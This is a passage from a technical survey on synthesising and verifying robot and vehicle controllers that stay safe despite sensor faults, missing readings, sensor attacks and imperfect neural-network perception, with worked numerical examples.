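Another approach is to determine how many assumption violations a controller can tolerate while still meeting its original guarantees. Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu developed an algorithm for this. According to a 2014 survey by Bloem and colleagues, a controller is *k-resilient* if it satisfies its guarantees whenever at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods long enough for it to recover. If tolerating violations of one assumption makes it harder to tolerate violations of another, the algorithm shows the engineer the best available compromises.

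Ehlers and Raman use the count to find mistakes in specifications. In their example, a delivery robot moves on a grid and must never hit an obstacle. Whenever it receives the signal "moveit", it must eventually visit a target region near the obstacle. The specification assumes that the robot's position changes as commanded and never by more than one cell at a time in either direction. It also assumes that "moveit" arrives only if the robot signalled "ready" in the previous cycle.

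Ehlers and Raman expected the robot to tolerate only one violation of the movement assumptions because the target region is so close to the obstacle, but the algorithm reported five. The specification did not require the robot ever to signal that it was ready, so a controller could avoid deliveries altogether and stay away from the obstacle. After Ehlers and Raman added the guarantee that the robot signals "ready" infinitely often, the count fell to one. An unexpectedly high count can therefore mean that a controller is avoiding its task.

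The count is of violated assumptions, and a single wrong reading can cause two violations in successive cycles. Suppose the robot moves exactly as commanded, but its position sensor is wrong in one cycle. The wrong reading does not match the position that the last command should have produced, which is the first violation. The next reading is correct, but it does not match the position that the next command should have produced from the wrong one, which is the second. A tolerance of one therefore covers a single wheel slip but not a single misreading.

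Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, extend the idea to a wide range of goals. In their games, a *disturbance* occasionally replaces the controller's move with a different one. They sort the states from which the controller can win without disturbances into three groups:

- States from which it can still win if the number of disturbances stays within a fixed limit.
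- States from which it can win after any finite number of disturbances, but not infinitely many.
- States from which it can win even if disturbances never stop.

Their algorithm finds a strategy that tolerates as many disturbances as possible from every state. It calls an ordinary game solver repeatedly, but the number of calls grows only linearly with the size of the game.

The middle group is empty if the goal is a safety property, because any violation happens after finitely many cycles and so after finitely many disturbances.

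These disturbances affect the controller's actions, but it always observes the resulting state correctly and can adjust its next move when something goes wrong. A controller with a faulty sensor may not notice the problem, so the three groups do not show how many sensor errors it can tolerate.

### Graded truth values

A controller that satisfies its guarantee in all but one cycle gets no credit for this in ordinary temporal logic, because □g is simply false. Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced *robust linear temporal logic* in 2016 to make such distinctions. It gives a formula one of five truth values. For "always p", they are:

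| Truth value | What happens in the run |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p holds in every cycle |
| 0111 | p fails in some cycles, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

The four digits show, in order, whether □p, ◇□p, □◇p and ◇p hold in the ordinary sense. Each formula is weaker than the one before, so a 1 is never followed by a 0.

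The implication compares the two values. "If A, then G" is fully true if the value of G is at least as high as that of A. Otherwise, it has the value of G. Let A be "the sensor is always right" and G be "the robot is always in its patrol area". For the implication to be fully true:

- If the sensor is always right, the robot must always be in the area.
- If the sensor is wrong only finitely often, the robot may leave the area only finitely often.
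- If the sensor is right infinitely often, the robot must be in the area infinitely often.
- If the sensor is right at least once, the robot must be in the area at least once.

A weaker assumption therefore still gives a guarantee, but a correspondingly weaker one. The second line makes the same trade-off as RATSY's robustness condition, but the engineer does not have to write it separately because the original formula already covers all four cases.

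The values rank failures by how often they occur. This suits requirements that a robot can satisfy again after breaking them, but it suits collisions less well. If a robot hits a person once and never again, the requirement "never hits anyone" gets the value 0111, the second-best of the five.

The graded implication does not remove the incentive to break an assumption either. Suppose the assumption is "the camera always has a clear view". If the robot blocks its camera by raising its arm after the first cycle and keeping it there, the assumption has the value 0001, and the robot has to satisfy its guarantee only once.

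### The probability that a controller still works

Benjamin Johnson and Hadas Kress-Gazit analyse how likely an already synthesised controller is to meet its specification with imperfect sensors. They combine the controller with a probabilistic model of its sensors and environment, then calculate the probability that the combined system satisfies each formula. If some probabilities in the model are unknown, they calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

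Sensor errors can affect guarantees for the same controller differently. Suppose a patrol robot's person sensor is wrong in one cycle in a thousand, independently of other cycles. The robot switches on its camera exactly when the sensor reports a person, so every sensor error breaks the guarantee that the camera is on exactly when a person is present. The probability that the camera is right for 1,000 cycles in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 cycles, it is about 0.005%.

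The robot can be guaranteed to visit all five regions infinitely often without relying on the person sensor. Ehlers and Raman's tool tests which outputs a controller can choose before it receives the current inputs. This robot's controller can choose the next region in advance, but it needs the current inputs to choose the camera setting. If it ignores the person sensor when choosing a region, the robot is certain to complete its patrols, however often the sensor is wrong. Before estimating any error rates, an engineer can use this test to find which parts of a specification need accurate readings.

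### Changing the specification after a violation

The methods so far prepare a controller for violations in advance. A robot can also respond to a violation by changing its specification and building a new controller. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) presents a system that does this in three steps.

A monitor checks the inputs before an action, the action itself and the inputs afterwards against every safety assumption. If this combination violates an assumption □ψ, the system replaces the assumption with □(ψ ∨ t), where t describes exactly the observed combination. It then tries to construct a new controller. If the weaker assumptions make this impossible, it searches for new skills, such as a different route, that would make the specification realisable again. A motion planner then tries to carry out these skills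 on the physical robot.

Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated the system on a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Its task was to take an empty cup to a loading table and a full one to an assembly table while avoiding obstacles. They caused three violations in one run:

| Violation | Weakening the assumption | Finding new skills | Constructing the new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stone moved to the spot where the robot was going to put a block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s |
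| The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s |
| A cone moved into the robot's path | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s |

The robot recovered each time. Most of the delay came from the search for skills, which is partly random. After the second violation, the search took 10.7 seconds to find two skills, but in another run it took 38 seconds to find a single skill that was enough.

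The demonstration tested changes in the world, with accurate information about them. A motion capture system measured the positions of the robot and the objects, and a person entered the state of the cup on a keyboard. If the motion capture system had falsely reported that the stone had moved, the monitor would have received the same inputs as for a real movement, and the robot would have made the same changes, weakening a true assumption and planning around a stone that was not there. If the system had missed a real movement, the monitor would have detected nothing.

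Meng and Kress-Gazit describe other cases in which new skills do not help. The robot may be unable to carry them out, for example because of severe errors in estimating its position, or the violation may have already put it in a forbidden state, such as the same region as an obstacle.

When no new skill is available, the robot may have to weaken its guarantees as well. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) try to weaken them as little as possible. One of their examples is a coal mine pump that must run when one sensor reports high water and stay off when another reports methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that the two readings are never high together.

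If the engineer drops the assumption, no controller can satisfy both guarantees when the water and methane readings are both high. Dropping one guarantee as well makes the specification realisable, but the resulting controller is poor because it either runs the pump all the time or never runs it, depending on which guarantee is dropped. A better solution is to weaken the first guarantee to □(highwater ∧ ¬methane → pump), so that the pump runs when the water is high and there is no methane. The second guarantee then keeps the pump off whenever there is methane.

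Georgescu and colleagues search for such changes automatically. Their algorithm can add a condition to the "if" part of a formula, add an alternative to the "then" part, or replace "immediately" with "eventually". If the specification is still unrealisable, the algorithm finds a way for the environment to defeat every controller and uses it to decide which guarantees to weaken. In all five case studies, the algorithm found a higher-ranked solution than a simple method that only deletes formulas, using an ordering the researchers defined themselves. They report that each of these solutions kept all the original guarantees and weakened only the assumptions.

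For the mine pump, this achieves less than it seems to, because it leaves open what the pump does when the water and methane readings are both high, the situation that prompted the change. The original guarantees require the pump to be on and off at once in that situation, so any run that includes it violates one of them. A controller that satisfies "if A, then G" can have such a run only if A is false in it. The new assumptions must therefore fail whenever both readings are high, and the guarantees then don't constrain the pump. The weaker guarantee, which covers high water only when there is no methane, is more useful because it leaves the pump off when both readings are high.

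A similar problem affects one of the suggested repairs for an arbiter. The original specification assumes that the shared resource is never locked, and guarantees that every request eventually succeeds and that no client has access during a lock. One repair assumes instead that the resource is unlocked infinitely often, so the controller can wait for a lock to end. The other assumes □((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a), where g₁ and g₂ mean that a client has access and a means that the resource is unlocked. This is logically equivalent to the guarantee that no client has access during a lock. If a lock never ends, the controller can serve a waiting client only by breaking this guarantee, which also makes the assumption false. Under a plain implication, the controller then satisfies the specification, just as the robot does by blocking its camera.

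The search also takes a lot of computation. For the mine pump, the algorithm examined 809 unrealisable and 3,762 realisable specifications. Of the realisable ones, 1,218 differed in meaning. Seventeen were among the best by the chosen ordering, and the algorithm merged these into one. Georgescu and colleagues consider this too slow for a controller that has to respond while it is running. They suggest that engineers predict likely violations and prepare the new specifications in advance.

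## Limits on how often, how many and how far sensors may be wrong

A limit on the total number of sensor errors can support a safety proof, but a robot that works for years will eventually exceed any fixed total. Engineers can instead base the proof on limits that apply afresh at every moment, such as window bounds, error bounds and fault counts. A fault count limits how many of a robot's sensors may be faulty at once.

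### At most k bad readings in any m cycles

Let aₜ be 1 if the reading in cycle t arrives and 0 if it is missing. Yang and Ozay, in *Safety Control Synthesis for Systems with Missing Measurements*, write the window bound as

aₜ + aₜ₊₁ + … + aₜ₊ₘ₋₁ ≥ m − k, for every cycle t.

Yang and Ozay call a pattern of missing readings "(m, k)-firm" if at most k of any m consecutive readings are missing. *Observability and controllability analysis of linear systems subject to data losses* (2016) uses the same name to mean that at least k of any m consecutive readings arrive. Both definitions allow two missing readings for (4, 2). For (7, 4), Yang and Ozay's definition allows four missing readings and the other allows three. For (10, 1), theirs allows one and the other allows nine. Below, "k in m" means at most k bad readings in any m consecutive cycles.

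The window also has to slide, so that the limit applies to any m consecutive cycles. Yang and Ozay define a variant that divides the run into fixed blocks of m cycles and allows k missing readings in each block. If two readings can go missing in each block of four, the last two of one block and the first two of the next can be lost, which makes four in a row. A specification that allows "two losses per four cycles" needs to make clear whether the limit applies to a sliding window or to fixed blocks.

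A window bound supports safety proofs because it limits how long a vehicle can travel blind. Suppose a delivery vehicle drives at 10 m/s and its camera takes ten readings per second. The camera may miss a person in at most two of any four cycles. Someone steps in front of the vehicle just after a reading and stands still. The next two readings may miss them, but the third cannot. By then the vehicle has driven for up to 0.3 seconds and covered 3 metres. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 10 metres to stop. The vehicle is therefore safe if its camera can detect people more than 13 metres away. In general, the distance is

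(k + 1)Tv + v²/2b,

where T is the length of a cycle, v the speed and b the braking power. If the bound applies to fixed blocks, the gap can last for four readings and the distance rises to 15 metres. If the premise is only that the camera fails finitely often, no range is enough.

The formula does not contain m, so limits of 2 in 4 and 2 in 400 allow the same longest gap. However, m determines how soon the next gap can follow.

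Suppose a camera may give at most k wrong readings in every m cycles, counting both missed and false detections. These numbers determine whether the vehicle can prove that a person was there. If two readings in every four may be wrong, two sightings could both be false, so proof requires a third. But the camera may also miss a real person in two of the four cycles, so the third sighting may never come. If only one reading in four may be wrong, at least three of the four show a person who stays in view, and two sightings are enough for proof. Proof is guaranteed only if m is greater than 2k.

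A sensor that fails at random will eventually violate a window bound. If the camera independently misses a person in 1% of cycles, three misses within four cycles occur about once per nine hours with a person in view, or about once per 386 days if the miss rate is 0.1%. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) allows for random losses. Its controller receives readings over a network that delays some and loses others, and it estimates the state from a model when a reading does not arrive. The guarantee is then a lower bound on the probability of staying safe.

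### Planning for the longest gap

Yang and Ozay study controllers that detect when a reading is missing. Each reading that does arrive gives the exact current state, so the controller does not have to track sets of possible states. It therefore plans only when a reading arrives, choosing a series of inputs long enough to cover the longest gap that could follow. If the next reading comes early, it drops the rest of the plan and makes a new one.

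The longest gap depends on recent history. For two in 4, the pattern works out as follows, with 1 for a reading that arrived, 0 for a missing one, and the latest reading last:

| Last three readings | Most missing readings that can follow in a row | Inputs to plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The length of a gap is not known in advance, so the controller's first input must be safe for every possible length. Yang and Ozay build a game in which each state combines the physical state with one of these histories. In each round, the controller chooses a plan, and the environment chooses the disturbances and the length of the gap. The standard algorithm for safety games then finds every starting state from which some controller can keep the system safe.

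In the first example, a car approaches a crossing while a pedestrian walks towards it. The car always knows its own position and speed, but it may lose the pedestrian's position in two of any four cycles. The set of safe starting states is the same as with perfect sensing, because the car can stop at the crossing without knowing where the pedestrian is. However, the missing readings delay the car, which tends to slow down even if the pedestrian has stopped, while a car with full information would accelerate. A car that never receives the pedestrian's position is still safe but can never cross.

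The window bound is therefore needed for progress but not for safety when stopping is safe and the controller notices every missing reading. In Yang and Ozay's second example, disturbances keep pushing the system, which may lose four of any seven readings. Missing readings do affect safety here, because they make the set of safe starting states smaller than it would be with full information.

A designer can also make the robot respond to the number of missing readings. In *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010), a robot must stop if two or more of three consecutive readings are missing. A further rule could slow it down after one missing reading. The robot then obeys these rules however many readings go missing. But the rules do not help if a camera reports "nobody there" when somebody is, because no reading is missing.

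### Three sensors, one of them faulty

A robot with several sensors for the same quantity can compare them. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Sensors* (Marzullo, 1989) represents each sensor by an interval that should contain the true value. The interval allows for the sensor's accuracy and the age of the reading. For example, if a distance sensor is accurate to 5 centimetres and the distance changes by at most 2 metres per second, a reading a tenth of a second old gives an interval of 25 centimetres on either side of the measured distance. A sensor is correct if its interval contains the true value, and faulty otherwise.

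If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f of their intervals. Marzullo's algorithm finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f intervals, and returns the interval between them.

Suppose a robot has three sensors for the distance to a wall, of which at most one is faulty:

- The laser gives 1.0 to 1.4 metres.
- The sonar gives 1.3 to 2.1 metres.
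- The radar gives 2.0 to 2.4 metres.

Values from 1.3 to 1.4 metres and from 2.0 to 2.1 metres lie in at least two intervals. The algorithm returns 1.3 to 2.1 metres. It includes the values in the middle, although they cannot be right, so that the program can treat the result like a single sensor's interval. The wheeled robot from earlier sections needs 1.31 metres to accelerate at 2 m/s, so it must not accelerate, because the distance may be only 1.3 metres. Averaging the midpoints would have given 1.7 metres and allowed the robot to accelerate.

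Either the laser or the radar must be faulty, but the robot cannot tell which. If the radar had given 3.0 to 3.4 metres, only the values from 1.3 to 1.4 metres would have been in two intervals. The result would then have been more precise than any single sensor's reading, and the radar would have been the faulty sensor.

The result contains the true value whenever at most f sensors are faulty, but it is useful only if it is narrow. Each end of the result lies in at least n − f of the n intervals, so at least n − 2f intervals contain the whole result. If n is greater than 2f, at least one such interval exists, and the result cannot be wider than that interval. But up to f of these intervals may come from faulty sensors and be arbitrarily wide, so n must be greater than 3f to guarantee that at least one comes from a correct sensor. Fewer sensors are enough if a sensor that fails always signals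 its failure, because the program can then ignore it.

| What the designer wants | Condition | Sensors for one fault | Sensors for two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result no wider than the widest interval | n > 2f | 3 | 5 |
| A result no wider than the widest correct interval | n > 3f | 4 | 7 |
| A correct result when failed sensors announce it | n > f | 2 | 3 |

A program that receives an interval also needs new rules for acting on it. Marzullo considers a reaction vessel whose relief valve must open when the pressure is too high. To prevent an explosion, the program should open the valve if *any* pressure in the interval is too high, even if that is sometimes unnecessary. It should add a catalyst only if *every* pressure in the interval reaches the minimum the catalyst needs.

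The limit on faulty sensors also has to apply over the whole time it takes to collect the readings. Suppose the laser is faulty in one cycle and the sonar in the next, so that only one sensor is faulty at a time. If the program combines the laser's reading from the first cycle with the sonar's from the second, it has two faulty readings. Marzullo therefore requires that at most f *different* sensors be faulty during any period as long as the algorithm takes.

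### When an attacker controls some of the sensors

Marzullo's method compares sensors that measure the same quantity. A robot may also have sensors for different quantities, such as position and speed, and work out its state from a series of readings. Suppose an attacker can make up to s of its sensors, always the same ones, report anything. Suppose also that the other readings are exact and the robot follows a known linear model. Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi, and later Yasser Shoukry and colleagues, found that the robot can still recover its state if and only if the state remains *observable* after any 2s sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings, over enough cycles, determine the state.

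To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose two states could both explain the readings, each with at most s attacked sensors. Together, the two explanations include at most 2s attacked sensors. The remaining sensors are not attacked in either explanation, so their readings fit both states. By the condition, these readings determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

To see why it is necessary, suppose that without a certain set of 2s sensors, the remaining ones cannot distinguish state x from state y. Split that set into two groups of s. If the robot is in state x, the attacker can make the first group report what it would in state y. If the robot is in state y, the attacker can make the second group report what it would in state x. The robot receives the same readings in both cases.

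Whether a robot can withstand an attack on its sensors depends on what they measure as well as how many there are. Suppose a robot moves along a line at constant speed, with two position sensors and ten speed sensors. If an attacker shifts one position sensor by a metre, both position sensors still agree with all ten speed sensors, and the robot cannot tell which position is right. These twelve sensors cannot withstand an attack on one, because removing both position sensors leaves only the speed. Three position sensors alone are enough, since successive readings from any one of them also give the speed. If every sensor measures the whole state, the condition becomes n > 2s, where n is the number of sensors and s is the number that may be attacked. This is the same majority that Marzullo needs.

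The robot may also need a lot of computation to find the attacked sensors. If five of 20 sensors are under attack, there are 15,504 possible sets of five. Shoukry and colleagues use a logic solver to avoid testing the sets one by one.

### One cause, several faults

Marzullo's algorithm gives a correct result as long as no more than f sensors are faulty, whether or not they fail independently. Marzullo still assumes independent failures, because the designer needs that assumption to justify a small f.

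Suppose each of three sensors is faulty 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more are then faulty at once about 0.0003% of the time, so it seems reasonable to assume at most one fault at a time. Now suppose that a power dip or a bad software update also makes all three faulty at once 0.01% of the time. The assumption is then false more than 30 times as often as before, although each sensor's fault rate has risen only from 0.1% to about 0.11%.

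A shared weakness can also make the faulty sensors agree. A robot is 1 metre from a glass door and 3 metres from a brick wall behind it. Its laser and camera see through the glass, so the laser gives 2.9 to 3.1 metres and the camera gives 2.8 to 3.2 metres. Its sonar detects the glass and gives 0.9 to 1.1 metres. With f = 1, Marzullo's algorithm returns 2.9 to 3.1 metres and identifies the sonar as faulty, so the robot accelerates towards the glass.

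Adding sensors of the same kind does not help when a single cause can fool them all. Marzullo proves that for a fixed f, the expected width of the result shrinks towards zero as the number of sensors grows, but only if their errors are independent. If a robot had a hundred cameras, glass could fool all of them at once, and their agreement would wrongly strengthen the evidence that the way was clear. The designer therefore has to choose f based on how many sensors a single cause can affect. If glass can fool two sensors, f must be at least 2, and the robot needs at least five sensors, with glass able to fool only those two.

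### A sensor that falls silent

Even a single fault can be a problem if nobody knows which sensor has failed. Rohloff's *Bounded Sensor Failure Tolerant Supervisory Control* studies controllers that observe events and decide which further events to allow. At most one sensor fails, at an unknown time, and reports nothing from then on. A controller may still fail to tolerate this even if it could do its job with any one of its sensors missing. Rohloff shows this with an example, which works as follows when applied to a loading bay.

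Either a lorry docks at a loading bay or a person walks into it, and a separate sensor detects each event. When someone then asks to open the bay door, the controller must open it if a lorry has docked and keep it shut if a person has walked in. If the controller knows the person sensor is broken, it can rely on the lorry sensor and open the door only if that sensor has reported. If it knows the lorry sensor is broken, it can rely on the person sensor and open the door unless that sensor has reported. But if either sensor may have failed and neither has reported anything, the controller cannot determine whether to open the door.

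Rohloff proves that a controller can produce exactly the specified behaviour if and only if three conditions hold. Two are standard and do not concern sensor failures. The third is that any two histories that could look the same after some permitted failure require the same decision. To test the third condition, he builds a larger model with one mode in which all sensors work and another for each sensor that may have failed. Standard methods for perfect sensors then apply to the larger model.

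He also considers a more flexible specification, which gives a minimum and a maximum set of behaviours. If the bay door does not have to open for every lorry, the controller can keep it shut whenever both sensors are silent. This is safe, but a lorry may wait forever.

### Errors of limited size

The theorems of Mitsch and colleagues deal with sensors that always deliver a reading, but not an exact one. With exact sensing, their robot may accelerate at speed v only if its clearance exceeds the distance given in the first section,

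D(v) = v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

A position error of up to Δp adds Δp to this distance at every speed. The true clearance then exceeds D(v) whenever the robot accelerates, so the proof for exact sensing still applies.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove safety when the speed reading is inexact. If it may be too low by Δv, the robot has to use D(v + Δv), where v is now the measured speed. The extra margin is

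vΔv/b + Δv²/2b + (A/b + 1)εΔv,

and it grows with the speed. For obstacles that move at up to V, the proven condition adds Vv/b + (A/b + 1)εV. This is how far an obstacle could approach before the robot has stopped. The guarantee is then that the robot does not hit anything while it is moving, since an obstacle can still run into a stationary robot.

With braking at 2 m/s², acceleration at 1 m/s² and a cycle of a tenth of a second, the distances in metres are:

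| Speed | Clearance with exact sensing | Extra for a position error of 10 cm | Extra for a speed error of 0.1 m/s | Extra for obstacles moving at up to 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 2 m/s | 1.31 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| 5 m/s | 7.01 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 2.65 |
| 10 m/s | 26.51 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 5.15 |

At 10 m/s, a speed error of 0.1 m/s requires five times as much extra room as a position error of 10 centimetres. Moving obstacles require even more room, because the robot does not measure their speed and has to allow for their maximum speed.

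An error bound must hold for every reading, so if a camera's error depends on distance and light, the bound Δp must cover the worst conditions and may become too large to be useful. It also does not cover missed detections.

Adding a margin is enough for the wheeled robot because its safety depends on a single distance. *Robust Myopic Control for Systems with Imperfect Observations* (2018) assumes a bound on the error in the system's whole state, ‖x_true − x_obs‖ ≤ Δ at all times. For such systems, finding every safe starting state requires tracking sets of possible states. *Efficient Safety Control Synthesis with Imperfect State Information*, by Yang and Ozay, proposes two methods that need less computation. Both look for a set of states that a controller can keep the system inside despite the noise. The methods are conservative, so they may reject safe starting states.

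A designer can also convert communication problems into an error bound. In *Communication-Aware Synthesis of Safety Controller for Networked Control Systems* (2026), each part of a larger system has its own controller, which needs the states of neighbouring parts but receives them over imperfect channels and so uses estimates. The paper derives a limit on the estimation error and shows that the error has the same effect as an extra disturbance, equal to the error multiplied by fixed matrices. A controller that is safe despite disturbances of that size is therefore safe with the estimates.

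### Faults and attackers

A proof that covers every reading within a bound also covers any reading within that bound that an attacker chooses. The proof for the wheeled robot covers an error of 10 centimetres whether it comes from noise or from someone manipulating the sensor.

Arguments about typical errors do not carry over in this way. Suppose the delivery vehicle's camera may miss a person in at most five of any 50 cycles. If the misses are random, the first or second reading usually shows a person who steps into the road. An attacker will cause all five misses in a row at that moment. The vehicle then travels for 0.6 seconds, or 6 metres, without detecting the person, and needs a range of 16 metres to stop in time. Averaging does not help against an attacker either. The mean of 100 readings with independent random errors is typically ten times as accurate as a single reading, but an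 attacker can shift all 100 in the same direction. Faults can also form a harmful pattern by chance, without an attacker, as when repeated spikes got past a filter in an aircraft's flight computer.

Engineers can search for the moments when sensor errors would do the most harm. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) presents a method for finding disturbances and measurement errors that drive a given controller into an unsafe state. These scenarios are specific to that controller, so a better one might stay safe in them.

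The reasons for believing the bound also differ between faults and attacks. For faults, an engineer can use test results and the manufacturer's specification, but an attacker has no reason to keep the error within the limits these suggest. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers attackers who want to remain undetected. In its example, a car at 100 km/h has to brake at least 40 metres before an obstacle, and its controller brakes at 60 metres. An attacker who can shift the distance reading by only 10 metres without setting off an alarm delays the braking to 50 metres, which is still safe. This bound depends on the alarm and does not apply to an attacker who no longer cares about detection.

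### How much safety an attack costs

Xiang and colleagues use the same logic as Mitsch and colleagues, but they measure safety instead of only proving or refuting it. They measure it as the shortest distance between the states the system can reach and the unsafe states, then divide the distance under attack by the distance without an attack. A ratio of 1 means the attack has no effect, and a ratio of 0 or less means they can no longer consider the system safe.

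In one example, a cooling system must keep a room that starts at 100 degrees from ever exceeding 105. It checks the temperature at least once a minute and cools the room if the reading is above 100 degrees. Otherwise, the temperature rises by 1 degree per minute. With accurate readings, the temperature never exceeds 101 degrees, which leaves a margin of 4 degrees. An attacker who can shift the reading by 0.3 degrees can make 100.3 look like 100, so the temperature can reach 101.3. This reduces the margin to 3.7 degrees, and the ratio of the new margin to the original is 0.925.

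They also measure how far the starting states are from the nearest start that could lead to an unsafe state. The cooling system can safely start at any temperature up to 105 degrees, with or without the attack, so this margin stays at 5 degrees.

Another example is a vehicle approaching an obstacle. It accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision at least once a second. Its first controller leaves no margin for sensor error. If the vehicle moves at 1 m/s and an attacker makes the speed sensor show 0, the controller may accelerate with the obstacle just over a metre away. The vehicle travels 1.5 metres in the next second and crashes.

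A second controller adds 2 m/s to the measured speed before deciding whether to accelerate. From suitable starting states, the vehicle always stays more than 2 metres from the obstacle. Xiang and colleagues calculate that an attack of up to 1 m/s on the speed sensor reduces this margin by at most 1.5 metres, or 75%, so the vehicle remains safe.

A hand calculation shows that the attack does not affect this margin. Let d be the distance to the obstacle. If the vehicle brakes from speed v, it stops (2d − v²)/2 metres from the obstacle. The starting condition is 2d > (v + 2)², so 2d − v² is more than 4 and the vehicle would stop more than 2 metres away. Braking does not change 2d − v². Under attack, the controller accelerates only if 2d − v² is more than 6v + 7, and a second of acceleration reduces it by at most 4v + 2. That leaves more than 5, so the vehicle could still stop more than 2.5 metres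 away.

The 75% figure is so high because the paper's description of the attacked system includes states that the vehicle never reaches, such as standing 1 metre from the obstacle. Xiang and colleagues note that their upper bounds may not be tight. A loose bound is still enough to prove that a vehicle remains safe. They also suggest using the bounds to compare designs, but loose bounds are less suitable for this because the design with the smaller bound may lose more safety.

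## Cameras and neural networks: contracts and probabilities

An engineer can take the error bound for a laser rangefinder from its data sheet and check it with a few measurements. This is harder for a camera, which only delivers an image. A *learned module*, usually a neural network trained on many example images, turns the image into a percept such as "pedestrian ahead" or "0.4 metres left of the lane centre". No data sheet gives a bound on the module's error. Verifiers therefore use other premises, which either restrict the module's outputs in each true state or assign probabilities to them.

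### Why "the camera reports the truth" is hard to prove

The premise □(B pedestrian ↔ pedestrian) is easy to write down. To prove that a learned module satisfies it, a verifier would have to specify which inputs should lead to which outputs. The input is a grid of pixel values, and no known formula picks out the grids that show a pedestrian. If engineers had such a formula, they could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

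The image also depends on much more than whether a pedestrian is there. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the module's output as h(x, e), where x is the true state of the system and e is the environment, including light, fog and rain. A car in the same position on the same road can therefore receive different outputs on different days. Miao and colleagues leave it to experts on the application to decide which environmental factors e includes.

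In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that a module that reports "pedestrian" should also output the evidence, the place and time to which the report applies, an estimate of uncertainty and the conditions in which the report is reliable. They want engineers to write these expectations down as contracts, but note that such a contract documents assumptions and is not itself a guarantee.

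### What a perception contract requires

A *perception contract* is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of outputs that the module may give there. It belongs to a particular controller and a particular safe set R, from which the controller never lets the system leave if perception is perfect. Let g(y) be the controller's command after output y, and f(x, u) the next state after command u in state x. The contract has to meet two conditions:

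- *Conformance*: h(x, e) is in M(x), for every state x in R and every environment e in a stated range.
- *Correctness*: f(x, g(y)) is in R, for every state x in R and every output y in M(x).

The safety proof is then short. If the system is in R, conformance implies that the module's output is permitted, and correctness implies that the next state is also in R. The same argument applies in every later cycle, so a system that starts in R stays there as long as the environment stays within the stated range.

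Suppose a car must stay within 0.8 metres of the lane centre, and in each cycle the controller moves it back by half of its estimated offset. If the true offset is d and the estimate is y, the next offset is d − y/2. This is between −0.8 and 0.8 exactly when y is between 2d − 1.6 and 2d + 1.6. With offsets to the left counted as positive, the contract can permit:

| True offset | Permitted estimates | Largest error to the right | Largest error to the left |
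|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −1.6 to 1.6 m | 1.6 m | 1.6 m |
| 0.4 m | −0.8 to 2.4 m | 1.2 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.8 m | 0 to 3.2 m | 0.8 m | 2.4 m |

When the car is at the left edge of its lane, the contract allows the module to overestimate the offset by 2.4 metres, because the car then only moves further towards the other side of the lane. The module must not report the car as right of the centre, because the controller would steer it out of the lane. A single error bound for all states would have to be 0.8 metres, so the contract accepts modules that such a bound would reject.

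*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) explains why a map that merely covers the module's behaviour is not enough. A map that permits only the module's actual output in each state and environment is as hard to analyse as the network. If the map instead permits every output in every state, the module conforms to it, but the proof of correctness fails because the car at the left edge could receive an estimate of −3 metres and end up 2.3 metres from the centre.

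To find a useful map between these extremes, they start from the controller and prove that the system would stay in a safe set with perfect perception. They then look for output sets that preserve this result and fit the module's recorded outputs. For lane keeping, the map's limits are linear functions of the state, with different coefficients in different regions, and program analysis proves that the car stays in its lane under these limits. Astorga and colleagues later represented contracts as decision trees, which determine the permitted set through a series of simple tests.

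*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to aircraft that land by camera. Earlier work had applied it to a single vehicle following a lane and, in one extension, to swarms flying in formation. Landing suits a contract that varies with the aircraft's state, because a position error of 10 metres matters little two kilometres before the runway but a great deal at touchdown.

### What is proven and what is only sampled

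Correctness concerns the controller, the vehicle's motion and the set M(x), which all have mathematical descriptions, so a verifier can prove it for every state in R. Conformance concerns the learned module in the real or simulated world. Hsieh and colleagues tested it on recorded pairs of true states and outputs, and later work on these contracts does the same.

A test of this kind can only limit how often the module is likely to violate the contract, whereas the safety proof requires that it never does. Suppose that 3,000 test images, drawn independently from the conditions in which the car will drive, contain no violation. This gives 95% confidence that the module violates the contract in fewer than 0.1% of images. At ten images per second, a rate of 0.1% would still mean one violation every 100 seconds on average.

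As with the wheeled robot's error bound, a single violation may not cause an accident, but it means the proof no longer applies. The premise "the module always conforms" is therefore as strict as □c, even though it permits large errors.

### Acting on the riskiest possible state

A program cannot look up M(x) while it runs, because it does not know the true state x. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse, taking an output y and finding the set of all states x for which M(x) contains y. If the module conforms, the true state is in this set. The robot on the line worked out its possible positions from a sensor reading in the same way.

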